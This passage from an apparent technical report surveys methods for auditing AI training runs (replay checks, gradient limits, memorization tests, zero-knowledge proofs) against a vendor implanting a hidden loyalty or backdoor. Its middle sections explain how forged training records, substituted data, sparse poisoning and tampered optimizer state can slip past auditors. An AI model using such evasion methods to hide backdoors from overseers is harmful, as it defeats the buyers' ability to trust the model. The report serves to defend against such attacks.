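| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6120 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.6012 |

The vendor saves only the checkpoints 0.5000 and 0.6012. The auditor repeats the three steps and might get 0.6013 on a different machine, which is within a tolerance of 0.001. If the vendor had secretly trained on a fourth example, with input 1 and right answer 1.0, its checkpoint would be 0.6411, about 0.04 away from the auditor's result, and the segment would fail the check. The record has to include the order of the examples because the same three in reverse would give 0.6526.

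The verifier also has to check where the run began. If the vendor says the initial weights were random, a statistical test compares them with the distribution the vendor named. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, this test could detect prior training after an average of seven steps for one image classifier and one step for another. If the run started from an existing model, the vendor has to supply a record for that model too. A model trained in many stages, like K2-Horizon, would need a record for every stage.

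To reduce computation, Jia and colleagues had the verifier replay only the training segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the data). Researchers have since found ways to forge records that pass. Several newer systems pick segments at random after the vendor has committed to its record.

Proof-of-learning was also designed against a weaker adversary, one who wants to fake a training record for less than the cost of training. A vendor hiding a secret loyalty has already paid for the training and might be willing to pay again for a convincing record.

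### Why honest reruns disagree

Computers round most results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, the first sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

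A training step involves a huge number of such sums. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain that a GPU may split one sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern specific to that hardware. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and then add, and in how they generate random numbers from the same seed. According to *CertiSum* (2026), the order of addition also depends on how the vendor divides the work among GPUs. An auditor with eight GPUs would therefore tend to get slightly different results from a vendor with thousands, even if all the chips were the same model.

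These differences are tiny at first but grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues retrained a small image classifier from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. After the full run of 78,000 steps, the new final weights were 96% as far from the original final weights as a separately trained model's would be. When they started from recorded weights and repeated one step, the figure was 0.1%. Replay therefore works on short segments, where the error from an honest re-run is much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

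### Forcing every machine to get the same answer

If the trainer and the auditor computed in exactly the same way, the tolerance could be zero. The auditor would compare hashes, and one hidden document in a replayed segment would change the hash.

The simplest approach is for the verifier to use the same type of GPU as the vendor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that repeated runs on one type gave identical results, while different types produced different models. Its method removes the difference by having the auditor follow the trainer's recorded rounding decisions. This worked for fully training an image classifier and fine-tuning GPT-2, across three types of NVIDIA GPU.

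Standard software only partly solves the problem. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. In Jia and colleagues' tests, this mode slowed training considerably, reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and still left the full rerun 57% as far from the original as an unrelated model. Training systems have improved since then. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that the one for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is deterministic from end to end. This is good evidence that a large vendor can make its own runs repeatable, although an auditor with different hardware might still get different results.

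Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn went further and made a whole pretraining run reproducible on different kinds of hardware. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every device and calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position. It also fixes the order of the training text in advance, so the order doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about a month. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or even a laptop and check for an exact match.

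Donaghy and colleagues report that training this way is about five times slower than with well-optimised PyTorch, but that figure excludes the hash taken at every step. With hashing included, the system processed 169,400 tokens per second against PyTorch's 1,136,000, or 6.7 times slower. They expect that moving the hashing onto the GPU will remove most of its overhead. Even so, few vendors would accept a fivefold slowdown on a frontier model unless a contract or a law required it.

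Checking the whole run is also slow. A typical step took 48 GPUs 28 seconds, so one H100 would need roughly 20 minutes to replay it and three to four years to replay all 80,957 steps. Gensyn addresses this by having many volunteers check different steps. A government could divide the work among several auditors in the same way, but together they would still need about as much computing as the original training.

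Fine-tuning is easier to replay exactly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Besides the weights and optimizer state, the checkpoints had to record the random number generator's state and the run's position in the data and the learning-rate schedule.

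The vendor in this system seals its record before the auditor samples any steps to check. The auditor then favours steps where the model's error or weights changed unusually. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this shortened the audit by 49% and 67% in two tests where the vendor had altered the step size, but lengthened it by 38% in a test where the vendor had skipped updates, because those steps looked ordinary. The researchers also chose the number of checks knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The system doesn't try to catch harmful data that the vendor has declared, since an exact replay would repeat the harm.

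### Measuring how much honest machines disagree

A vendor that won't change its software needs an auditor who can tell rounding from cheating. Jia and colleagues set the condition

$$\max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\varepsilon(t)$ is the error of an honest replay from step $t$ and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance between two independently trained models. This leaves a wide range of possible tolerances. A tolerance near the top of the range would accept almost anything, so later systems measure honest errors first and set the limit just above them.

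*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient is the set of slopes, one per weight, that the training program uses to calculate an update. After replaying a segment, the verifier calculates the gradient at its own final weights and at the vendor's, using the same examples. In the toy model, with input 2 and correct answer 1.4, the slope is −0.79 at the verifier's weight of 0.6012 and −0.47 at the dishonest vendor's weight of 0.6411.

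A real model has millions or more of these differences. OVIG sorts them by size and checks them at a series of percentiles, so that averaging doesn't mask a large change to a few weights. To set limits on the differences, Su and colleagues replayed honest training on ten types of GPU, recorded the largest differences and multiplied them by three. With limits set on one training dataset, OVIG wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments from another.

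No attack passed in their tests. Some attacks were shortcuts, such as dropping a tenth of each batch or training at lower precision than declared. A more sophisticated attacker knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers while staying inside them. This attacker changed 86% of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, when there were no limits, and none under OVIG's limits. Su and colleagues also tested the same attacker against a limit on weight distance instead. It changed none of the answers if the verifier checked every step, but all of them if checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.

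Widely spaced checkpoints make the record much smaller. For a modelled run of a million steps, saving every 2,000th step instead of every step cut storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB, a factor of 1,996. Verification then added 14.3% to the computing needed for training, with a committee of five replaying 5% of the segments. Replaying 10% would add 28.4%. These figures leave out the initial calibration, and they come from training only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, whereas the agency's model has 70 billion parameters.

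The 0% success rate also applies only to segments that the committee opens. OVIG deters cheating elsewhere by making the vendor pay a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. For the modelled run, the deposit was about $493. This deterrent assumes that vendors want to maximise their profit and that most of the committee is honest. It suits a vendor tempted to save on computing, but a hostile state that wanted a model loyal to it inside a government would risk $493, and nobody knows what deposit would deter it. OVIG also does not cover attacks on the optimizer's saved state.

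Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, designed a system for scientists who check each other's work. The verifier first trains a full model as a reference. A statistical program compares the gradients of that run with those the other scientist reported. The verifier then replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each and calculates

$$e = \frac{\|\hat{w} - w'\|}{\|\hat{w} - w\|}$$

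where $w$ is the segment's starting weights, $w'$ is the recorded result and $\hat{w}$ is the verifier's result. The error is therefore a share of the distance that the weights moved.

The tests covered three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer had poisoned the labels or reversed part of the gradients, and replay accounted for nearly all of the detection. The statistical program could barely distinguish honest runs from ones whose final part was made up, because the forger had copied the statistics from real training. Replay on its own missed 31% to 49% of runs in which only a tenth of the steps were made up, almost always because the random sample included none of those steps.

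Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. Once that run existed, replaying each new submission took less than 1.5 seconds. The initial computation might be tolerable for a laboratory that checks many small models of the same design, but it rules out the full system for an agency that buys one large model.

SciCheck also shows how loose a calibrated tolerance can become. On the image-recognition network, where the GPU's calculations didn't repeat exactly, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In the toy example, the vendor with the hidden fourth example has an error of 0.0399 ÷ 0.1012, or 0.39, which would pass under a tolerance of 0.84.

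Nguyen and colleagues also note that their protocol doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run, so someone could commit segments from an honest run and submit a different model. An agency should check that each segment ends on the weights where the next one starts, and that the last checkpoint's weights have the same hash as the 140 GB delivery. Comparing hashes takes so little compute that the agency can do it for every segment, including those the auditor never replays.

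### Fixing the data order and testing the model's memory

A vendor could try to find a false dataset that would lead to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues make this harder by calculating the random seed from the data:

$$\text{seed} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_n \,\|\, r)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the hashes of the training documents, and $\|$ joins them end to end. The vendor picks $r$, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public program then turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents.

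If the vendor later removes one document from the declared list, the seed changes and gives a completely different order, which the checkpoints from the real run won't match. The rule also prevents a vendor from declaring that training began near the final weights. It also prevents a vendor from designing a document to push the weights in a useful direction at a particular moment, because the vendor can't know what the weights will be when that document comes up.

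The auditor now needs a way to tell whether the checkpoints match the declared order. Replaying every segment would cost too much, so Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. They define memorization of a document $d$ by weights $W$ as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

where loss is a measure of the model's error, and held-out documents are ones the vendor kept out of training. Suppose that at checkpoint 7 the average held-out loss is 3.10 and the loss on $d$ is 3.08, so memorization is 0.02. At checkpoint 8 the two losses are 3.05 and 2.90, so it has risen to 0.15. The jump suggests that the model trained on $d$ between those checkpoints. One document is weak evidence, since losses vary for other reasons, so the auditor looks at a sample from each segment.

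The same measurements can put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the vendor skipped. The auditor finds the jump below which 10% of held-out documents fall. If the vendor had skipped a whole segment, about 10% of the segment's documents would also fall below that threshold. If only 2% do, the vendor skipped at most about 20% of the segment (2 ÷ 10).

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and on published Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. On average, memorization of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had seen it. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints, and the tests used 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

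The test can show that the vendor didn't use a document it declared, but it can't reveal a document the vendor used and didn't declare, because the auditor needs the text to measure the loss. This is a serious limitation for an agency worried about a secret loyalty. To find undeclared data, the auditor has to replay segments. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to a single segment, both the unusually large weight change and the replay revealed it, but the few documents needed for a backdoor could still go undetected.

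The seed rule also requires the vendor to have its data ready before training on it. Vendors can often do this, as the Apertus team did. But reinforcement learning produces data during training, so the method doesn't cover stages such as the one used for K2-Horizon's five specialist copies.

### Replaying only the last layers

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) designed Proof-of-Training-Steps specifically to catch backdoors. An auditor checks each training step as it happens, so a run with a problem can be stopped before the vendor pays for the rest of it.

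The auditor runs the batch through the whole model but updates only the last layers, which turn the model's internal calculations into words. Not updating the earlier layers hardly affects the result for a single step, because both sides calculate the update from the same starting weights. Over several steps, the auditor's earlier layers fall out of date and the check gets worse. Skipping the earlier layers' updates made verification up to three times faster than training.

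The tests involved fine-tuning models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to refuse harmless requests or obey harmful ones. For most models, the last layer changed noticeably when the vendor declared clean data but 10% of a batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2-1B, the change was noticeable only at 50%, although checking a few more layers helped. The method requires the vendor and verifier to use identical hardware, and it is poorly suited to LoRA, which doesn't update the layers the method examines.

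Ten per cent of a batch is a much higher share of poison than Anthropic's researchers used. Their 250 documents were a tiny fraction of the training data, and a vendor could spread them over many batches. Seddik and colleagues didn't test attacks that sparse. Checking every step would also cost at least a third as much as training, more than most governments could afford for a frontier model.

### What the auditor needs

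All these systems assume that the verifier can see the training data and the weights, at least for the segments being checked. They differ in what else they require:

| System | What the verifier compares | Largest model tested | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Weights | ResNet-50, an image classifier | A trusted verifier |
| Choi and colleagues | Memorization, then weights | 1 billion parameters | Data fixed before each stage |
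| Donaghy and colleagues | Exact hashes | 1.61 billion | Vendor uses special, slower software |
| Xia and colleagues | Exact training state | 14 billion, added weights only | Deterministic software; auditor doesn't collude |
| Su and colleagues | Gradients | 4 billion, partly trained | Honest majority; profit-seeking vendor |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Weights and gradient statistics | 500,000 | Verifier trains a reference model |
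| Seddik and colleagues | Last-layer weights | 1.5 billion | Identical hardware |

Vendors will resist opening their data, which may include trade secrets or personal information. Jia and colleagues let the vendor publish hashes of its data first and reveal only the examples in the segments under review. This protects less of the data the more often training repeats it. If the auditor checks 3% of the steps in each epoch, a run with 200 epochs exposes $1 - 0.97^{200}$, or 99.8%, of the dataset, while a run with one epoch exposes 3%. Language models often make about one pass through their pretraining data, so this arrangement could suit the agency's vendor well. The memorization test would need its own sample from every segment.

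Choi and colleagues suggest running the replay on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The vendor would give the auditor hashes and load the full data and weights only on that cluster. An evaluator outside the buying agency should be able to repeat the check, in case an official who controls the cluster reports a false result.

The auditor also needs suitable hardware. A vendor may use chips that nobody else can buy, or so many chips that even one segment is too expensive for the auditor to repeat. For such cases, Choi and colleagues propose that the vendor re-run the chosen segment itself and save checkpoints more often. The auditor would then pick a shorter segment from the new record, and the two would repeat this until a segment was short enough for the auditor to recompute.

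## Can a false training record pass a replay check?

Researchers have shown several ways to make a false training record that passes a replay check. Later designs block the known forgeries, but nobody has proved that any replay check resists every possible forgery. A vendor implanting a secret loyalty might only need to alter a few segments of an otherwise honest run and hope that the auditor replays different ones.

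### Making a record without training

Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging a record would cost at least as much as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced a counterexample the same year. Their forger has the final weights and the training images but no record of the run, and works as follows:

1. The forger draws random starting weights from the declared distribution. It then rearranges them so that the largest number sits where the final model has its largest weight, the second largest where the final model has its second largest, and so on. The start is now close to the finish, but the numbers still follow the right distribution.
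2. It fills the gap with made-up checkpoints, each closer to the next than the verifier's tolerance.
3. It alters the training images slightly, until the model learns almost nothing from them.

When the auditor replays a segment, the weights barely move, so the result is still within tolerance of the next checkpoint even though no training connects the two checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, forged records of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed and took less time to make than the 78,000 steps of honest training. The forger's changes to the images were too small to see.

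Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack stopped working on a second set of images when the verifier required checkpoints closer together. They also found an attack that takes much less computation and needs no altered images. The forger makes up the checkpoints as before and declares a tiny step size.

In the toy example, suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and the vendor wants to pass off the weight 0.6411, which came from a run with a hidden example. The vendor writes down checkpoints from 0.5000 to 0.6411 at intervals of 0.0009 and declares a step size of one ten-millionth. When the auditor replays the first segment from 0.5000, the weight is still 0.5000 to four decimal places. The next declared checkpoint is 0.5009, which is within the tolerance, so the segment passes. Every other segment would pass for the same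 reason. The check would not flag the tiny step size because it compares only weights, though a person reading the settings might find it suspicious.

Fang and colleagues' other attack exploited the original rule of replaying only the largest weight changes. If the verifier checked five segments per epoch, the forger computed five real updates with a large step size and made up smaller ones for the rest, so the verifier always picked the five real updates.

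### What later designs fixed

The tiny-step attack works because the tolerance is a fixed distance. Fang and colleagues proposed accepting an error only if it is no larger than the distance the weights moved in the record or in the replay, whichever is smaller. In the toy example, the replayed weight barely moves, so an error of 0.0009 far exceeds this limit. The rule rejected all the forgeries known at the time and still accepted honest runs with a step size 100 times smaller than usual. Choi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues also measure the error relative to the movement.

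A relative tolerance can still be too loose. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the auditor happened to draw the segment in which the forger had stopped training after 35 of 50 steps and made up the rest. The error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 for that network, so the segment passed.

Random draws stop a dishonest vendor from influencing which segments are checked. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the auditor reveals a fixed number of draws one epoch at a time, the vendor will know when the last one has appeared and can safely falsify the rest of the run. The auditor should therefore reveal the draws only after the vendor has committed to the whole run. Choi and colleagues' seed rule also prevents the vendor from rearranging the starting weights.

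None of this proves that replay checks are secure. Fang and colleagues showed that each step has a tightest workable tolerance, but nobody knows how to calculate it, or how to pick a small set of segments whose correctness would guarantee the rest.

There is also no proof that someone who holds the final weights can't find a route to them that takes less compute and uses only valid training steps. Fang and colleagues tried reordering the data and inventing new data, and both attempts failed, but they accept that future attacks might succeed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proof-of-learning that resists such attacks as an unsolved problem.

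### Different data, almost the same update

The attacks so far use invented checkpoints. A vendor could instead keep its real checkpoints and lie about the data, because different examples can change the weights in the same way, a property researchers call forgeability.

In the toy run's second step, an example with input 1 and right answer 0.9 moved the weight from 0.580 to 0.612. An example with input 2 and right answer 1.32 would have moved it by exactly the same amount. If the record falsely listed the second example, an auditor who replayed the step would still get 0.612 and have no reason to doubt the record.

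Finding a substitute is easy with one weight, but in a real model the substitute has to match the slopes for millions or billions of weights at once. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, searched through batches that left out a chosen example and kept those whose updates came closest to the real ones. They produced what they counted as valid records for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data.

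Whether such records would fool a careful auditor depends on how much honest replays differ. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the errors from forgery and from honest replay on models with up to 5.7 million parameters. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the forgery error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the usual 32-bit format, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise format common in language-model training. When the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16, the two errors were sometimes about the same size.

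A large language model's batch contains far more than 100 examples, so one substitution would affect the average even less. The auditor may also need a loose tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who sees errors of about $10^{-8}$ on its own GPU, while an honest run from a different GPU could be off by $10^{-6}$. A tolerance loose enough to accept the honest run would also let a forger's errors be 100 times larger.

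Documents that teach a loyalty would probably be harder to replace in a false record than ordinary ones. Suliman and colleagues found that forging worked best on examples the model already predicted well, because these barely affect the weights. A document that teaches the model something new affects them more. This effect may shrink as the model learns the loyalty, so a vendor could find later poisoned documents easier to replace than the first.

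The theory also partly favours the auditor. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that only a very small share of possible examples could stand in for a given one, but it analyses only a single replaced step. It leaves open whether a forger could let the weights drift slightly in one step and correct them in a later one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known ways of choosing substitute examples.

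The most practical protection is again Choi and colleagues' seed rule. It fixes the data and their order before training starts, so the vendor can't search for substitutes afterwards.

### The odds of catching a few false segments

Even with a perfect test for each segment, the auditor has to replay the right ones. Suppose a run has $N$ segments, the vendor has falsified $m$ of them, and the auditor replays $k$ chosen at random. The chance of catching the vendor is

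$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

If half the segments are false, each check has a 50% chance of landing on an honest one. Five checks all do so with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%, so the auditor catches the vendor 97% of the time. If only a few segments are false, the chance is close to

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

If 5 of 10,000 segments are false and the auditor replays 100 at random, the chance of checking at least one false segment is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to replay about 45% of the run.

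| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 100 checks catch the vendor | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 500 | 99.4% | 59 |
| 50 | 40% | about 580 |
| 5 | 4.9% | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |

Saving checkpoints more often wouldn't solve this. The results in the lower rows depend on the share of the run that the auditor replays, and the same number of checks covers less of the run when the segments are shorter.

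These odds are good enough for the problem proof-of-learning was designed for, which is a vendor faking training to save money. To save half the cost of training, the vendor has to fake about half the steps, and a few checks will expose that. Faking 5 segments in 10,000 would save only 0.05% of the cost, which is too little to justify the risk.

A vendor that falsifies its training record to implant a loyalty, rather than to save money, needs only enough false steps to teach the model that loyalty. If 250 poisoned documents were enough, as in the Anthropic experiments, and each had 1,000 tokens, they would fill less than a tenth of one GPT-3-sized batch. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their own system would catch a scientist who plants a backdoor in one segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the network.

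Financial penalties don't easily make up for such low odds of detection. Su and colleagues give a formula for the deposit that would make cheating unprofitable, which includes how much the deception is worth to the vendor. With a 4.9% chance of detection and their assumed 0.5% false alarm rate, the deposit would have to be about 22 times that value, minus the contract price. If a loyal model inside a government were worth $100 million to a hostile state, the vendor would need to deposit roughly $2 billion.

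The table also assumes that a false segment always fails when the auditor replays it. Su and colleagues tested this assumption for a check based on the distance between weights. On an image classifier, their attacker changed 60% of the targeted predictions without failing the check, even though the verifier replayed every step. None of these changes passed their own gradient-based check.

### Would a small alteration show up later?

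A replay reveals a false update only in the segment where it happened. Suppose the hidden example moves the toy weight to 0.6411 and the vendor trains honestly from then on. The next segment starts at 0.6411 in both the vendor's run and the auditor's replay, so the two agree.

Test scores may not reveal tampering during training. Su and colleagues attacked two models during training runs of 10,000 steps, interfering in 100 steps for each of ten chosen predictions. All ten attacks succeeded on both models. The image classifier's accuracy fell by 0.08 percentage points, and the language model's next-token accuracy rose by 0.02 points.

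Choi and colleagues' memorization test wouldn't help either, because it can't find undeclared documents and its signal fades as training continues.

Choosing segments that look unusual helps an auditor catch a careless vendor, and a large weight change or a sudden jump in error is worth investigating. But a vendor that knows the selection rule can make the false segments look ordinary and draw the auditor's attention elsewhere, as the attack on the original verifier showed. Skipped updates also look ordinary, and they slowed down Xia and colleagues' audit. An auditor should therefore check unusual segments in addition to a random sample, not instead of one.

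Replaying all of the final phase is more promising. Later training might weaken an early implant, so the vendor has a reason to add it near the end. The last stages are often short, so replaying them in full may be practical. If the auditor replayed the last 500 of the 10,000 segments and 100 random ones from the rest, a vendor could no longer hide anything in the last 500, but one that falsified five earlier segments would still escape detection about 95% of the time. None of these replay studies tested whether an implant made that early would survive the rest of training.

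### Deviations the newest systems exclude

Published detection rates apply only to the kinds of cheating each system covers. Seddik and colleagues assume that the vendor starts planting the backdoor at the first training step, so their results don't show how well the method catches one planted late in a long run. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test records forged specifically to pass replay.

OVIG, the system from Su and colleagues, covers only deviations that change the gradient enough to exceed its limits. It also depends on those limits being set honestly. A vendor that supplies the supposedly honest runs used to set them could make the limits wide enough to allow a later attack, so the agency should have its auditor set them.

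OVIG excludes attacks on the optimizer's saved state, which leaves another gap. Suppose the toy optimizer adds half of the previous movement to each new step. At a weight of 0.6012, the previous movement was −0.0108, so the next step should include an extra −0.0054. If the vendor saves a false previous movement of +0.0900, the next step includes an extra +0.0450 instead. The auditor loads the same false figure, gets the same result as the vendor, and passes the segment.

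The auditor could find the false figure by replaying the previous segment, which should have ended with −0.0108. If the auditor replays 100 of the 10,000 segments, the chance of finding the tampering is 1%, the same as for a single altered segment.

Fang and colleagues tried a related attack in which the forger controls how the optimizer combines its updates, which the original proof-of-learning scheme also excludes. The forger's weights moved steadily towards those of the model it wanted to claim, but were still far from them after as much computing as honest training takes. This is some reassurance against a thief who has to reproduce a particular model exactly. A vendor implanting a loyalty has an easier task, because any weights with that loyalty will do.

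## Could a cryptographic proof remove the need to trust hardware or see the data?

In principle, a vendor could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its declared run produced the delivered weights, without revealing its data or relying on a chip maker's key. That would support claims 2 and 3, even against a government able to pressure Intel or NVIDIA. But proving one step of fine-tuning still takes thousands of times as long as the step itself, and nobody has proved the full pretraining of a large language model.

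### What the vendor proves

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a training run, the vendor would do the following:

1. Commit to the training data, the settings and the starting weights.
2. Commit to the new weights after each training step.
3. Prove that each step followed correctly from the committed values. This covers the forward pass (running the examples through the model), the backward pass (calculating the slopes) and the update.
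4. Combine the proofs of all the steps into one.

The agency already holds the 140 GB of final weights, so it can check them against the last commitment if the vendor reveals the random numbers it used to make that commitment.

To prove a step, the vendor first writes it as equations. In the toy model, it can count in hundredths so that every number is whole. With weight $w$, input $x$, right answer $y$ and new weight $w'$, the equations are

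$$p = xw, \quad e = p - y, \quad g = 2xe, \quad 20w' = 20w - g$$

In the honest step, $w$ is 50, $x$ is 2 and $y$ is 140. The prediction $p$ is then 100, the error $e$ is −40, the slope $g$ is −160 and $w'$ is 58. If a hidden example had moved the weight to 61, the last equation would fail, because its left side would be 1,220 and its right side 1,160. The vendor couldn't fix this by changing the example, because the vendor has already committed to it.

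### Checking a sum without adding it up

A step in a large model involves a vast number of such equations, most of them sums of products. Most systems that can handle large language models prove these sums with a method called sumcheck, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

Suppose the vendor claims that four hidden numbers add up to 17. The numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the vendor finds a formula that produces them when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1:

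$$f(a,b) = 3 - a + 2b + 3ab$$

The check has two rounds and a final test:

1. The vendor adds the formula's values for $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ and sends the result, $8 + a$. The verifier tries $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for $a$, say 4, which makes $8 + a$ equal 12. The vendor sends $f(4,b) = -1 + 14b$. At $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ this gives −1 and 13, which add up to 12.
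3. The verifier picks a random $b$, say 3, which gives 41. The vendor then proves from its commitment that $f(4,3)$ is 41.

If the vendor had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so checking the line at a point picked at random from an enormous range would almost certainly expose the lie. Checking a sum of four numbers takes two rounds, and checking a sum of eight million takes only 23. Real systems also mask the vendor's messages so that they reveal nothing about the hidden numbers.

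### What the agency gives up if the data stays hidden

The vendor can hide its data and weights more easily than its methods. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public part of the proof essentially contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Hiding the data also defeats one of the main purposes of binding, which is to give auditors the real training data to search for signs of a hidden goal. A proof shows that the vendor used the data it committed to, but not whether any of that data is poisoned.

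Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a partial remedy called ZkAudit. The vendor proves the training, then answers an auditor's questions about the hidden data and proves each answer. An auditor could ask, for example, how many documents mention a certain politician. This helps only if the auditor thinks of the right question. An agency worried about a secret loyalty should therefore insist that an independent evaluator read the data, and should use the proof to confirm that the run used that data.

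### Where the cost comes from

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, often about 256 bits long. Multiplying two such numbers takes several smaller multiplications, and most proof software doesn't use the GPU's fastest circuits for AI.

The vendor also has to convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places. GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers and round as they go, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), consider this difference acceptable for proving a model's answer but not for proving its training. Like an honest rerun on a different machine, a fixed-point version of the training would probably end with different weights from the ones the vendor delivers. The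 vendor could avoid the mismatch by training in fixed point, but Xia and colleagues list the effect on accuracy as an open question.

Non-linear functions add more work. Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, which take many sums and products to express. The vendor and verifier instead agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the vendor proves that every pair it used is in the table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each softmax input into five parts and looks each part up in a table of 65,536 entries.

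The proof must account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, Liao and colleagues' system allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one 80 GB card only because it handles one layer at a time. All of this work must be repeated for the next training step.

### Progress since 2023

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues proved a complete training run for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that sorts records into two classes. They used a 4 GB dataset of 262,144 records.

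*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which works on neural networks and merges the proofs of each training step into a single short proof of the whole run. Checking that proof takes about a tenth of a second, however many steps the run had. Generating it took 22 minutes per step in an early version and about 15 in the published version, both on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving time varies greatly between designs. *zkDL* (2023) had already reported proving a step in under a second for an eight-layer network of similar size.

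For language models, researchers have concentrated on LoRA, which adds weights called an adapter. Liao and colleagues handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times, but Xia and colleagues could not find which model size those times were for.

| System | What it trains | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | Under 10 minutes for the whole run, after about an hour of preparation |
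| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues | Adapters for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapters, model size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |

Xia and colleagues tested the system from Liao and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving a training step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as performing it, depending on the length of the text. At that rate, an adapter that took one GPU a day to train would need 14 to 30 years of GPU time to prove.

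### An illustration: 100,000 steps

Suppose a vendor trains an adapter for a 13-billion-parameter model over 100,000 steps, and each step takes 249 seconds to prove. This is only an illustration, since nobody has proved such a run. One GPU would need 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. If each step also needed 554 seconds for new commitments, the total would be about two and a half years.

Liao and colleagues measured steps with only one training example each. With 64 examples per step, the work could take 64 times as long, between 51 and 163 years. The vendor could divide the steps among a thousand GPUs and finish in three to nine weeks, but it would pay for the same amount of computing.

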